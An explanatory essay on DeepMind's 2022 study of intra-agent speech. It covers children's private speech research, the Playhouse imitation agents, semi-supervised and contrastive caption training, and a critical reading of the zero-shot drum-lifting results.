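# Intra-agent speech and zero-shot task acquisition: the 2022 DeepMind study by Greg Wayne and colleagues

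## Children's private speech and the simulated house

Intra-agent speech is language that an artificial agent generates for its own use. In *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) tested whether such language could help an agent act. They used only captions, which are sentences that describe what the agent sees. For example, an agent in a simulated house might learn the word "drum" from captioned pictures and learn to follow instructions by imitating recordings of people, with no instruction in those recordings concerning a drum. The researchers tested whether such an agent could obey "Lift the drum".

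The researchers trained a network to caption images of the house, using many images without captions and comparatively few with them, and then used its captions as extra training material for the imitating agent. With as few as 150 captions about drums, the agent could often lift a drum or say what colour it was, though less reliably than an agent trained on recordings of people doing these tasks. Yan and colleagues call this ability zero-shot, meaning that the agent had not practised any task with the object. The agent may well have seen drums before, since they could appear in the background of recordings of people doing other things.

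Ten people wrote the paper, eight of them at DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one at Isomorphic Labs. Greg Wayne, who is listed last, had earlier worked on neural networks that can read from and write to a memory. He later spoke publicly for Project Astra, Google's prototype of an assistant that sees, hears and talks with people in real time. In Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*, Wayne likens Astra to "a little parrot on your shoulder". That announcement does not mention the 2022 method.

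The method started from a comparison with children. Children see far more than anyone describes to them, whereas language models learn from billions or trillions of words. Children also get some extra language practice by talking when nobody is listening, and psychologists have long suspected that this talk affects what they do next. Yan and colleagues asked whether a machine could benefit similarly.

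### From talking aloud to thinking in words

Private speech is talking aloud to oneself, as when a four-year-old mutters "no, the big one first" over a puzzle. Inner speech is talking to oneself silently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, writing in 1934, was one of the first to study inner speech systematically.

On Vygotsky's account, private speech and inner speech both grow out of conversation. A parent helping with a puzzle directs the child with words, and the child directs the parent too. Later the child says the guiding words alone and aloud, and they come to direct the child's own actions. The talk gradually shrinks to whispers and muttering, then becomes silent verbal thought. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, describe Vygotsky's view that speech puts a barrier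 between an impulse and the act, so that a child can hold a plan in mind instead of grabbing the nearest piece. Vygotsky's collaborator Luria likewise wrote, in *Experimental Analysis of the Development of Voluntary Action in Children*, that a child who can follow other people's instructions later becomes able to follow orders it gives itself in internal speech.

Jean Piaget, by contrast, considered young children's private speech egocentric and a developmental dead end, according to the summary Fernyhough and Fradley give in *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (2005). In *Private Speech* (1968), Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm compared the rival theories and added four studies of their own. Fernyhough and Fradley count that work among the evidence that children talk to themselves more as a task gets harder. This pattern fits Vygotsky's theory better, since there would be little reason for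 private speech to increase with difficulty if it did not help children with the task.

Vygotsky thought inner speech was more condensed than ordinary speech, with fewer words that each carry more meaning. In his account, speakers drop the subject of a sentence first, because they seldom need to tell themselves what they are thinking about. They keep the predicate, so inner speech concerns actions and relations more than things. The evidence for condensation is mixed. In their 2023 review, *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, Fernyhough and Borghi note that questionnaires detect it, but studies that train people to describe single moments of experience have not always found it.

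The captions in the 2022 study do not resemble children's private speech. One of them, "i can see a yellow duck on the green bed", is a full sentence that describes objects but no action. The network learned from captions written by people who had been told to give enough detail for another player to find the object. In Vygotsky's terms, these people were producing social speech, which the agent then used privately.

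### What talking to oneself does for people

Yan and colleagues cite several human studies, including one by Fernyhough and Fradley, for the claim that self-directed speech affects performance. Fernyhough and Fradley gave 46 children aged five and six a puzzle called the Tower of London, in which the child moves coloured balls between three pegs, one at a time, to copy a target arrangement. Each child attempted four puzzles, needing between two and five moves, and four more a week later. The experimenter told the children they could talk if they liked. A rater then watched the videotapes, separated social from private speech, and sorted the private speech into irrelevant chatter, audible talk about the task, and muttering or silent lip movements.

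Nearly nine in ten children talked to themselves at least once, and they talked most on puzzles of medium difficulty. The most common combination was silence and success on two-move puzzles, task talk and success on three- and four-move puzzles, and task talk and failure on five-move puzzles. Children who talked aloud about the task more in the first session also solved that session's puzzles faster when age and general talkativeness were controlled for. This is a correlation, and a rather fragile one, because it disappeared when each level of difficulty was analyzed separately, and first-session talk did not predict performance a week later. Social speech also peaked on the medium-difficulty puzzles, so the peak is weak evidence about private speech in particular.

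Such a correlation cannot show whether the talk helps or merely accompanies good work. To find out, Lidstone and colleagues had children aged seven to ten do Tower of London puzzles while either repeating "Monday" once a second, which blocks both private and inner speech, or tapping a foot at the same rate, which distracts without using words. In a first experiment with 30 children, the two conditions gave the same results. But these children had hardly planned, making their first move after about three seconds however hard the puzzle was.

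So the researchers had another 30 children work out each solution in their heads and announce the number of moves before touching anything. This time, repeating "Monday" did lower the share of correct solutions, which is experimental evidence that words help children plan. However, the children slipped up at saying "Monday" on 20% of puzzles and at tapping on only 9%, so the verbal task may just have been harder. Still, the more children talked to themselves on four-move puzzles, the more their performance tended to drop when they had to say "Monday" on those puzzles (a correlation of 0.47), as one would expect if the blocked speech had been helping them.

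There are more experiments on self-talk in sport. Hatzigeorgiadis and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Talk and Sports Performance*, pooled 62 effect sizes from 32 studies of self-talk interventions and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. Corcoran and Steele (2023), in *Self-talk interventions and sport/motor performance*, give the 95% confidence interval as 0.38 to 0.58. The interventions worked better for fine movements than for gross ones, and better for new tasks than for well-practised ones. These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than the correlations found in children, but the participants used self-talk because researchers had asked them to. Fernyhough and Borghi add that the sports literature often doesn't distinguish silent speech from audible speech.

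Other researchers struggled to reproduce Luria's results on his more specific claim, that speech comes to govern a child's movements. Yan and colleagues cite Tinsley and Waters, who published a replication and extension in 1982, but David Bloor found evidence against the Vygotsky–Luria theory in his doctoral thesis. The theory predicts that when a verbal task and a motor task interfere with each other, the motor task should be disrupted more. Bloor found no such overall effect. Which task was disrupted more depended on how well the required response matched the signal. He proposed that the verbal and motor systems compete for limited capacity but are otherwise independent.

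There is also some reason to doubt that people need inner speech for an object like a drum. Fernyhough and Borghi find that inner speech can help with attention, memory and switching between rules, but that results on categorisation are mixed. Mongolian has separate words for light and dark blue, and its speakers find a colour faster when the others on display fall under the other word. Giving them a verbal task at the same time disrupts this effect. Yet in another experiment, a similar task had no effect on how people conceptualised simple objects and pictured actions. Fernyhough and Borghi suggest that inner speech matters most when naming is difficult and for abstract concepts such as justice. Inner speech might still help with the drum, since an agent with 150 captions to learn from may well find naming difficult.

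A newer theory gives naming a larger role in seeing. In *Rethinking inner speech through linguistic active inference*, Yao (2025) starts from the view that the brain continually predicts sensory input, and proposes that inner speech supplies categories that sharpen those predictions when the evidence is poor. For example, someone who silently says "kettle" while looking at a blurred grey shape would see it as a kettle sooner, but would sometimes be wrong.

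The theory came three years after the DeepMind paper, and there is little direct evidence for it. In an abstract for Gauker's *Symposium on Inner Speech* (2026), Yao concedes that most experiments on language and perception supplied the words from outside, so they provide little evidence about words that people produce for themselves. Yao's own test uses videos of everyday objects that come into focus over ten seconds. Viewers press a key when they recognise the object and type what it is, while either repeating "aluminium" or tapping a foot. If the theory is right, people who can use inner speech will guess early and sometimes have to start again, so their recognition times will vary more. Blocking inner speech should make recognition slower and less variable, mainly in people who habitually think in words. Pilot data from 24 people are consistent with these predictions, and a preregistered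 study is planned.

### The Playhouse

DeepMind already had a place to try the idea on a machine. The Playhouse is a simulated 3D house with a randomised set of rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, full of furniture, toys and household objects. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the Interactive Agents Team (2021) recorded people in the Playhouse and trained agents on the recordings. Nine of the 2022 paper's ten authors belonged to that team, and Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap were effort leads.

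Two people at a time entered the house, each controlling an avatar that could walk, handle objects and send text. One of them, the setter, received a prompt, such as to ask whether an object existed. The setter explored the house, then turned the prompt into a specific question, such as whether any room without furniture contained a blue duck. The other, the solver, answered the question or carried out the instruction. Setters could sometimes invent their own tasks, and one asked the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

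The team collected 275,676 five-minute episodes for training and 34,399 for testing, 2.94 years of play in all, with 778,808 different instructions. Yan and colleagues put the total at about 2 billion image frames. None of the frames had captions, so the 2022 study had many unlabelled images to work with.

The team trained the agent on the recordings using behavioural cloning. The network receives what the solver saw and read up to a given moment, and training raises the probability it assigns to the solver's next action, whether that was a step, a turn of the head, a grab or a typed word. Training uses no information about whether the task succeeded. The team could not practically write a scoring rule for every request a person might make, and having people score an agent that began by moving at random would have taken far too long. Imitation produced an agent competent enough for people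 to want to keep playing with it.

People who played setter to the 2021 agent judged it successful in over 70% of interactions, about three-quarters of the success rate of human solvers. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a later version that also learned from people's judgements of its behaviour and reached 92% of human performance.

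The 2021 agent did not generalise zero-shot to nouns or verbs missing from its recordings. The team tested the noun "drum" by adding recordings of people interacting with drums. With less than 12 hours of these, the agent reached its best performance at lifting a drum and naming its colour. For a new verb, "to clear", about one hour was enough.

Captions may not save human time by comparison. Yan and colleagues had 80 people write 78,000 captions, which took 4,000 hours, or about three minutes per caption. At that rate, 150 drum captions would take nearly eight hours to write, and the 585 in the larger version of the experiment would take about thirty. But captions do remove the need for anyone to demonstrate a task, because a person can describe a drum in a still image even if nobody in the recording ever touched the drum.

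## How the agent learns to caption and how captions shape its behaviour

Yan and colleagues trained their captioning network, which they call the caption model, and froze it before training the agent. They separated the two stages for simplicity, although children develop speech and behaviour together and a single agent could in principle do the same.

### Treating a missing caption as a hidden variable

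Researchers usually train a caption model by raising the probability it assigns to the captions people have written for images. But people had captioned only a tiny fraction of the Playhouse frames. Semi-supervised learning tries to use the unlabelled images as well. The simplest version is self-training, in which a model labels the remaining images and then learns from its most confident labels. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, warn that this can reinforce the model's mistakes. They instead treated the missing label as a hidden variable, an unrecorded factor that helps to explain the image. Their labels were categories, such as which digit a picture shows, whereas Yan and colleagues used whole sentences.

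The method needs three networks. If x is an image and y is a caption, the caption model q(y|x) gives the probability of each caption given the image. The image decoder p(x|y) gives the probability of an image given a caption. The language prior p(y) gives the probability of a caption without reference to any image.

In principle, the probability of an image is the sum of p(x|y) × p(y) over every possible caption. Kingma and colleagues could compute such a sum because they had few categories. But the caption model has a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10³⁶ different ten-token captions. Yan and colleagues therefore maximised a variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds log p(x) and that a computer can estimate from a few sampled captions:

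log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|y)] − KL(q(y|x) ‖ p(y))

Here E is the average over captions drawn from the caption model, so E[log p(x|y)] measures how well the decoder can rebuild the image from its caption. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(y|x) − log p(y), which grows as the captions depart from sentences the prior makes probable. A high bound therefore requires captions that are informative about the image and resemble what people write.

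Maximising the bound also pushes the caption model towards the true posterior, the caption probabilities that follow from the decoder and the prior by Bayes' rule. Mnih and Gregor (2014) explain in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* that the gap between such a bound and log p(x) measures how far the caption model is from this posterior. With the decoder and prior fixed, improving the caption model narrows the gap.

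Miao and Blunsom (2016) had already used sentences as hidden variables in *Language as a Latent Variable*. They trained one network to shorten a sentence so that another could reconstruct the original, with a pretrained language model as the prior. This prior favoured very short sentences, so they multiplied the divergence by 0.1 to reduce the prior's influence. Yan and colleagues' formula gives the divergence full weight.

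The caption model is fairly small. A 20-layer convolutional network turns a 96-by-72-pixel image into 432 vectors, and a four-layer transformer uses these to generate the caption one token at a time. The language prior is a separate transformer that the researchers trained on the text of the human captions and then froze. Another network compresses each image into 432 tokens, each with 512 possible values, and the decoder predicts these tokens from the caption instead of predicting pixels directly.

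### Why the training is reinforcement learning

Neural networks usually learn by adjusting their weights slightly, which requires working out how a small change in each weight would affect the result. This is difficult with captions because they are discrete, so a caption can't shift slightly from "drum" towards "ball". Researchers can trace a small change in a continuous hidden variable through the decoder, but Miao and Blunsom noted that this technique does not work when the hidden variable is text.

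The alternative is to sample captions, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. The gradient of the bound is the average, over sampled captions, of

∇log q(y|x) × [log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log q(y|x)]

The factor ∇log q(y|x) is the change in the caption model's weights that would make caption y more probable, and the bracket sets the size and sign of that change. The formula follows from the identity ∇q = q × ∇log q, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate. The bracket also depends on the caption model's weights, through log q(y|x), but this dependence adds nothing to the gradient on average because the probabilities of all captions sum to one.

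This is reinforcement learning, with the caption as the action and the bracketed expression as the reward, which no person supplies. The reward is higher when the decoder can rebuild the image from the caption, as measured by log p(x|y), and when the caption resembles human ones, as measured by log p(y). The term −log q(y|x) adds a bonus for captions to which the model currently assigns low probability, which discourages it from settling on one sentence too early. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews the general connection between reinforcement learning with such a bonus and variational inference.

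Suppose an image shows a red drum on the floor, and the caption model samples two captions. The numbers below are invented logarithms of probabilities, so values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

| Caption | Image decoder, log p(x given y) | Language prior, log p(y) | Caption model, log q(y given x) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red drum on the floor" | −100 | −8 | −3 | −100 − 8 + 3 = −105 |
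| "a red ball on the floor" | −110 | −6 | −2 | −110 − 6 + 2 = −114 |

The caption model is initially wrong here, giving the ball caption a probability of about 14% and the drum caption about 5%. The prior also gives the ball caption a higher probability, perhaps because people mention balls more often. But the decoder gives the image a much higher probability when the caption is "drum", and this advantage of 10 outweighs the ball's advantage of 2 under the prior.

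Both rewards are negative, so using them directly would push both captions down. Measured against their mean of −109.5, the drum caption scores +4.5 and the ball caption −4.5, so training reinforces the drum caption by 4.5 and discourages the ball caption by 4.5. Mnih and Gregor prove that subtracting a number that does not depend on the sampled caption leaves the average gradient unchanged, and they found that it makes the estimates much less noisy. (The mean of two samples does depend on them. This halves the average gradient but keeps its direction.)

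The example describes a plain policy gradient. Yan and colleagues instead optimised the caption model with V-MPO, an algorithm developed by Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (*V-MPO*, 2019) for tasks such as video games and controlling simulated bodies. V-MPO learns to predict the expected reward and measures how far each sample's reward is above or below that prediction. It discards the lower half of the batch, gives exponentially more weight to the better of the remaining samples, and limits how much the model can change in one update. In a batch of only these two captions, V-MPO would make the drum caption more probable and ignore the ball caption, which would become less probable only as a side effect.

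### What the labelled images add

The example assumed that the decoder already connected the word "drum" with the look of a drum. It has to learn this from labelled images. For these the caption is known, so the researchers could train the networks directly, by maximising

log p(x|y) + log p(y) + log q(y|x)

For labelled images, the decoder learns to predict the image from the human caption, and the caption model learns to write that caption. The full objective adds these two terms to the bound for the unlabelled images. Kingma and colleagues explain that the caption model's term, log q(y|x), is needed because the bound doesn't involve the network that predicts labels when the label is known, so without the term that network would learn only from unlabelled data. Miao and Blunsom used labelled pairs because their network rarely produced reasonable sentences early in training, which made the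 sampled gradient very noisy.

Labels also fix what the words mean. Without them, the caption model and the decoder could converge on a code in which "lamp" stands for a drum, and the decoder would rebuild the images just as well. The prior would not prevent this, since it only measures whether a sentence is plausible as a caption and does not take the image as input. A few captioned images of drums can rule out such a code, and the unlabelled frames then provide many more drums to learn from.

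In *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, Gong and Gong (2026) prove a related result about image compression, for codes whose beginning alone gives a rough version of the image. Such a code can give the best possible pixel reconstruction at every length even when its entire first half is statistically independent of the image's caption. The theorem shows that good reconstruction need not produce anything like a caption, although it does not concern sentences used as codes.

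### Picking out the image instead of drawing it

The image decoder must predict 432 tokens, which can hold up to 3,888 bits, whereas a ten-token caption can hold at most about 120. Much of what it must predict is therefore detail that no caption would mention. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) had criticised this kind of model for wasting capacity on such detail. To find out whether the decoder was a disadvantage, Yan and colleagues also built a contrastive variant, in which a classifier picks the captioned image out of a batch.

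One network, f, turns each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and another, g, does the same for the caption. The dot product of the two vectors is the score for the pair. The classifier converts the scores into a probability that the caption belongs to image j:

P(j) = exp(f(xⱼ)·g(y)) / Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(y))

The researchers trained the classifier to find the image for a caption and the caption for an image. They treated both the human captions and the caption model's own samples as correct matches. Each batch contained 2,176 images, 2,048 of them unlabelled.

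The reward then uses log P(j) in place of log p(x|y). The preprint's appendix shows why this works for large batches. Suppose caption y belongs to image xⱼ and the other images in a batch of B are random.

1. If image i were the match, the probability of the whole batch would be p(xᵢ|y) multiplied by p(x) for every other image. By Bayes' rule, P(j) is this product for image j divided by the sum of the products for all the images. Dividing top and bottom by p(x) for every image leaves P(j) = rⱼ / Σᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ = p(xᵢ|y) / p(xᵢ). The ratio rᵢ is the factor by which the caption makes image i more probable.
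2. Taking logarithms gives log P(j) = log p(xⱼ|y) − log p(xⱼ) − log Σᵢ rᵢ.
3. The sum is B times the average ratio, so log Σᵢ rᵢ = log B + log(average of rᵢ).
4. In a large batch, the average is close to its expected value over random images. This is the integral of p(x) × p(x|y)/p(x), or simply of p(x|y), which equals 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the term disappears.

What remains is

log P(j) ≈ log p(xⱼ|y) − log p(xⱼ) − log B

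Neither log p(xⱼ) nor log B depends on the caption, so subtracting them doesn't change the average gradient for the caption model, just as subtracting the baseline didn't change it in the drum example.

Yan and colleagues confusingly call log P(j) the classifier's cross-entropy "loss" and describe it as proportional to log p(x|y). The cross-entropy loss is normally −log P(j), as van den Oord and colleagues write it, and training the classifier minimises it. The caption model's reward is +log P(j), which differs from log p(x|y) by an added constant, not a factor. The formula for the classifier's two-way training also lacks a minus sign. Minimising it as printed would teach the classifier to choose the wrong pairs, so the error is presumably in the notation and not in the experiment.

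The approximation in step 4 becomes inaccurate when a caption is very informative. The average includes the matching image, and if the caption makes that image 10,000 times more probable, then in a batch of 2,176 this image alone adds about 4.6 to an average that should be close to 1. As Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, a contrastive estimate of how much a caption reveals about its image therefore cannot exceed log B, or about 11 bits for this batch size. Once a caption singles out its image, further detail adds almost nothing to this part of the reward.

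Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the estimate falls short of the true value even when that value is below this ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, the estimate reaches at most 1.19 bits with four examples and 1.93 with 64. They also point out that contrastive training determines the ratio r only up to an unknown factor for each caption. This doesn't affect the classifier here, because the factor cancels when the classifier divides by the sum over images.

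Both kinds of reward are still in use. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) describes current captioning methods that reward a caption when a model can regenerate the image from it and others that reward a caption when it retrieves the original image from a collection.

### Training the agent on the captions

In the second stage, the agent learns from the recordings of people in the Playhouse, and the frozen caption model supplies sentences about what the solver sees. These captions describe the view rather than the action, so while the solver puts a pear on a table, the caption might be "i can see a red drum near the bed". They also supply far more language than the recordings do, since a five-minute episode contains only about four instructions on average.

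Yan and colleagues kept the agent design from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. A transformer combines the image with the text the agent reads and passes the result to a memory network. The memory network feeds two outputs, one that produces words and one that produces movements. The 2021 version had about 57 million weights.

Training this network minimizes the total of three losses, each averaged over the recordings in a batch and summed over time. In the formulas, o is what the agent has seen and read so far, and c is the caption for its current view.

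The caption loss trains speaking:

−log πₗ(c | o)

Here πₗ is the probability that the agent's language output assigns to the caption. The agent also uses this output to answer questions, so an extra input indicates whether the target is a caption or something the person in the recording said.

Learning to produce the word "drum" does not teach the agent to understand it in an instruction, because the caption loss never gives the agent the caption to read. The caption-matching loss trains this understanding:

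−log D(x, c) − log(1 − D(x, c′))

The agent reads a caption as text, and an added classifier, D, estimates the probability that the caption fits the current image x. The mismatched caption, c′, comes from another recording in the batch, although it may sometimes fit by chance, since many rooms contain a bed. The 2021 agent had already trained on a similar task that used the setters' instructions instead of captions. But the agent could not learn about drums from those instructions once the researchers had removed every one that mentioned a drum.

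The behavioural cloning loss trains acting:

−log πₗ(w | o) − log πₘ(m | o)

Here w and m are the words and movements of the person in the recording, and πₘ is the probability the agent's movement output assigns to those movements. Through this loss, the agent also learns to answer questions. The total loss is the unweighted sum of all three.

None of this training shows the agent how to lift a drum. It can probably do so because it combines two things it has learned separately. It learns from the recordings that "lift the duck" means going to the duck and grabbing it, and likewise for many other objects. It learns from the captions which object the word "drum" refers to. Both kinds of training change the same transformer and memory, so the agent may respond to "lift the drum" as it does to "lift the duck", by going to the object named. For questions about colour, the caption loss also provides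 practice at producing phrases such as "red drum".

This explanation is an interpretation. Yan and colleagues state that the caption loss changes the parts of the network that select actions, and they compared agents trained with and without each loss. But they did not check whether the network internally represents drums in the same way as familiar objects. If the explanation is right, such captions should help much less with a new verb, because they do not describe how anyone carries out an action.

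The agent can also learn the caption model's mistakes. If the caption model often describes drums as stools, the caption loss trains the agent to do the same, and nothing in the second stage corrects the frozen model.

The agent needs captions only during training, so the researchers could delete the caption model afterwards. When someone tells the finished agent to lift a drum, it produces movements from the image and the instruction alone. This makes it different from a child who talks through a puzzle while solving it, and from later agents that use language they generate as they act.

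## What the 2022 experiments found

In three experiments, Yan and colleagues tested how much the unlabelled images improved captions, how well the caption model learned the word "drum" from a few hundred examples, and whether an agent trained on its captions could follow instructions about drums. Between the preprint and the NeurIPS conference paper, they added some measurements and a second test object, and withdrew one claim.

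### Captioning with fewer labels

The 78,000 human captions describe frames that the researchers drew at random from the Playhouse recordings. A red box marked one random object in each frame, and a participant described that object and where it was. On average, an image contained 12.9 objects and a caption described 1.2 of them.

The researchers trained the generative variant, the contrastive variant and a supervised model, which learned from the labelled images alone. They trained each with the full set of captions and with smaller sets. Two of their measures compare a model with human captions: the log probability it assigns to them, and CIDEr, a standard score for similarity in wording. The other two check a model's captions against the simulator's record of what is in view. Object precision is the share of mentioned objects that are there, and colour-object precision is the same share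 for pairs such as "green duck". The researchers divided both by the corresponding figure for human captions, so a score of 1 means the model was as accurate as people.

Both semi-supervised variants beat the supervised model on log probability, CIDEr and colour-object precision, including when captions were scarce. They did as well as a supervised model trained on three times as many captions. Because there were only 78,000 captions in total, the researchers could observe this threefold advantage directly only for variants trained on about 26,000 or fewer.

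On object precision, however, the variants were only about as good as the supervised model. The preprint did not include this measure, and in it Yan and colleagues wrote that their methods performed best on every metric. They now suggest that the unlabelled images taught the models which colour goes with which object. That would fit the training method, since a decoder can rebuild a picture of a duck more accurately if the caption gives the right colour.

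The semi-supervised models exceeded human colour-object precision when trained with all the captions. But the comparison favoured the models, because the measure ignores everything a caption leaves out, so a model can score well by mentioning one large, obvious object. In an example from the preprint, a person described a green robot and a yellow lamp on top of a wooden rack and a violet lamp underneath, risking three colour errors. The model's caption for the same image was "i can see a wooden shelf at the wall". People also had to describe whatever was in the red box, however small or awkward, while the model could pick something easy. And people may have lost points for calling a colour by a different name from the simulator's, which did happen in the third experiment.

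The captions were also unreliable. For example, the model described a green car near a brown helicopter where a person saw an orange helicopter near a green bus.

### Learning the word "drum"

For the second experiment, the researchers deleted every labelled image that showed a drum or had a caption mentioning one. They also deleted the unlabelled images recorded under an instruction that mentioned a drum. Drums remained only in unlabelled images where they happened to be in view, for instance while someone took a ball off a shelf. The researchers then put back varying numbers of drum captions and trained the generative variant and the supervised model on each amount.

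With 585 drum captions, the semi-supervised model mentioned a drum in about 70% of the images that contained one, against just over 20% for the supervised model. When it mentioned a drum, it was right about 80% of the time, against 40% for the supervised model. At these rates, if 100 test images contained a drum, the semi-supervised model would find about 70 of the drums and report about 18 that were not there, while the supervised model would find about 20 and falsely report about 30.

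The preprint described the two models' false positive rates as the same. This rate is the share of images without drums for which a model's output mentions a drum. The rates can look almost equal even when one model's precision is twice the other's. For example, 18 false reports among 10,000 images without drums give a rate of 0.18%, and 30 give a rate of 0.3%.

The 70% figure is a poor guide to how often the model would mention an ordinary object. If people describe 1.2 objects out of 12.9, even a perfect imitation of them would usually fail to mention a drum. But the researchers had put back only images whose captions mentioned drums, so every labelled image with a drum had a caption about it. As they point out, this is why a perfect score on the test is 100%. The model may therefore have learned to mention a drum whenever one appeared, which would be useful for the next experiment, where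 the agent needed many sentences about drums.

Yan and colleagues also estimate, but did not test, that the supervised model would need more than 300 times as much data to match the semi-supervised one. If that factor applies to the 585 captions, the supervised model would need more than 175,000 captions about drums, over twice as many as they had collected in total. Extending a curve that far is guesswork, and the measured gap of 70% to 20% is much better evidence.

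### Lifting a drum and naming its colour

The third experiment used these caption models to train agents. The researchers removed 9,344 interactions with instructions about drums from the recordings the agent would imitate. Drums were still visible in 4.4% of the frames, counting any drum larger than a pixel.

They then tested each agent on two tasks it had never trained on, with 1,000 episodes of each. Each episode began in a randomly arranged house with a drum in the same room as the agent. The drum had one of ten colours, some of them easy to confuse, such as pink and magenta. After a delay of up to ten seconds, the agent received either "Lift the drum." or "What is the color of the drum?". It scored 1 for lifting a drum or giving the right colour, and 0 for lifting anything else, giving any other answer, or doing nothing useful for two minutes.

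People averaged 0.98 on lifting but 0.51 on colour. The researchers attributed the low colour score mainly to strict marking, which required the simulator's exact name for the colour, so someone who called cyan "light blue" would get no credit. The human-normalised reward is each agent's score divided by the human average.

Their main chart compares seven kinds of training, each repeated with three random seeds:

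| Label in the chart | Training | Human-normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| B | Recordings without drum instructions | Poor on both tasks |
| +C | B plus the caption loss | Plotted, but not discussed in the text |
| +M | B plus the caption-matching loss | Plotted, but not discussed in the text |
| +CM, or G585 | B plus both losses, with 585 drum captions | Above 0.5, about 70% of the +D agent's performance |
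| G150 | As G585, with 150 drum captions | Similar to G585 on colour, slightly lower on lifting |
| S585 | As G585, with the supervised caption model | Significantly below G150 |
| +D | B plus the 9,344 drum interactions | Just over 0.75 on lifting, just under 0.8 on colour |

The main result is the large improvement from B to +CM. Both agents saw the same recordings, and neither had an instruction about drums to imitate, so the improvement must come from the captions. Reducing the number of drum captions from 585 to 150 lowered performance only slightly. The paper's conclusion attributes the 70% figure to the 150-caption agent, but the results section gives it for the 585-caption agent.

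Normalising makes the colour scores look higher than they are. Since people scored 0.51, a normalised reward of 0.8 means that the +D agent gave the expected answer about 40% of the time. An agent with 70% of its performance would give it about 28% of the time, still well above the 10% that an agent could get by always answering "red" (a normalised reward of about 0.2). The lifting scores need almost no such correction, and the +CM agent succeeded in roughly half of its lifting attempts.

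In the preprint, Yan and colleagues also tested the agents on a teddy bear, which people in the training recordings had been instructed to handle. All the agents lifted it and named its colour equally well, whatever extra training they had received. Learning about drums from captions therefore did not make them worse with this familiar object.

For the proceedings, the researchers repeated the main experiment with the teddy bear as the new object. They report a "similar result" but give no numbers in the main text. They also show frames from a session in which a person asked the +CM agent to take the drum to the bedroom, put it next to a guitar, put the guitar on top of it and hand it over. The agent also answered questions about where the drum was. The researchers call the session typical but give no success rates for these requests, so it shows that the agent can do more than the two scored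 tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

### What the captions cost

The estimates of about 30 hours for 585 drum captions and 8 hours for 150 assume that someone has already found images with drums. The researchers got their 585 drum captions from a random sample of frames, where drum captions made up less than 1% of the total. The simulator's records would make these images easy to find in the Playhouse, but in a real house someone would have to search for them.

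The drum recordings took far longer to make. They took about 1,560 person-hours if the 9,344 interactions were whole five-minute episodes with two players, or about 200 person-hours if each interaction was a single instruction, which took 39 seconds on average. The total is unclear because the researchers use "interactions" and "episodes" interchangeably.

Teaching an agent about drums takes fewer recordings than that, however. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had already shown that less than 12 hours of drum recordings was enough for the agent to reach its best performance. Each recording involves two people, so that is at most 24 person-hours. Writing 150 captions instead would take about 16 fewer person-hours, but the agent would do noticeably worse.

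The drum captions also come on top of the general ones, which took most of the 4,000 hours. At a saving of 16 hours per object, the agent would have to learn roughly 250 new objects to save as much time as the general captions took. This rough estimate may be too harsh, because the captioning experiment suggests that a smaller general set might be enough, and the same captions could improve the agent in other ways. But the researchers did not test whether the drum result holds with fewer general captions, so their evidence that the method saves human time is weak.

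### In what sense the agent acquired a task zero-shot

In their abstract, Yan and colleagues define zero-shot as "without any related task-directed experience". Drums in the background and human captions about drums are therefore consistent with the zero-shot claim.

Even so, the background drums were probably essential. Without them, the caption model would have had only the few labelled images to learn from, much like the supervised model, and the agent would have seen few drums to connect with the word. Instead, drums appeared in 4.4% of some two billion frames, or tens of millions. But seeing drums was not enough, because the baseline agent saw the same frames and performed poorly.

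The filtering may also have missed some drum demonstrations. The researchers removed interactions whose instructions mentioned drums, and they state that no demonstrations with drums remained. But some setters gave open instructions, such as one to take "any object that you like" and hit a tennis ball with it. A solver could have picked up a drum in response, and a filter based on the instruction would have missed it. The best answer to this concern is again the baseline agent, which had not learned to lift a drum when asked, even if a few such episodes remained.

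The words "task acquisition" are harder to defend. The agent could already lift things and name colours, so it learned only a new noun. Yan and colleagues themselves frame the question this narrowly at one point, asking whether an agent can perform tasks with a new object "just by learning to name it", and their experiments support the conclusion that it can. But in the abstract they conclude that agents can "learn new tasks efficiently", though they tested no new kind of action. They could have tested the verb "to clear", which DeepMind had used for this purpose the year before.

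Wayne and colleagues also contrast their work with studies of compositional generalisation, in which an agent faces new combinations of things it learned separately. The contrast seems overstated, since the agent probably obeys "Lift the drum" by combining a verb and a noun it learned separately. The new element is that it learned the noun through a different kind of training, which nobody had designed with the task in mind.

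The preprint's evidence comes from one new object, a drum. The repeat with a teddy bear makes it less likely that the result was specific to drums, but both are toys that an avatar can pick up. The error bars reflect differences between training runs, not between objects. Outsiders would find it hard to test more objects because the code and data are proprietary.

The agent benefited from the content of the captions and not just from having millions of extra targets to predict, though other targets might also have improved its vision. The best evidence is the S585 agent, which had the same losses and drew on the same 585 human captions. Its caption model found fewer drums and was more often wrong about them, and the agent performed significantly worse.

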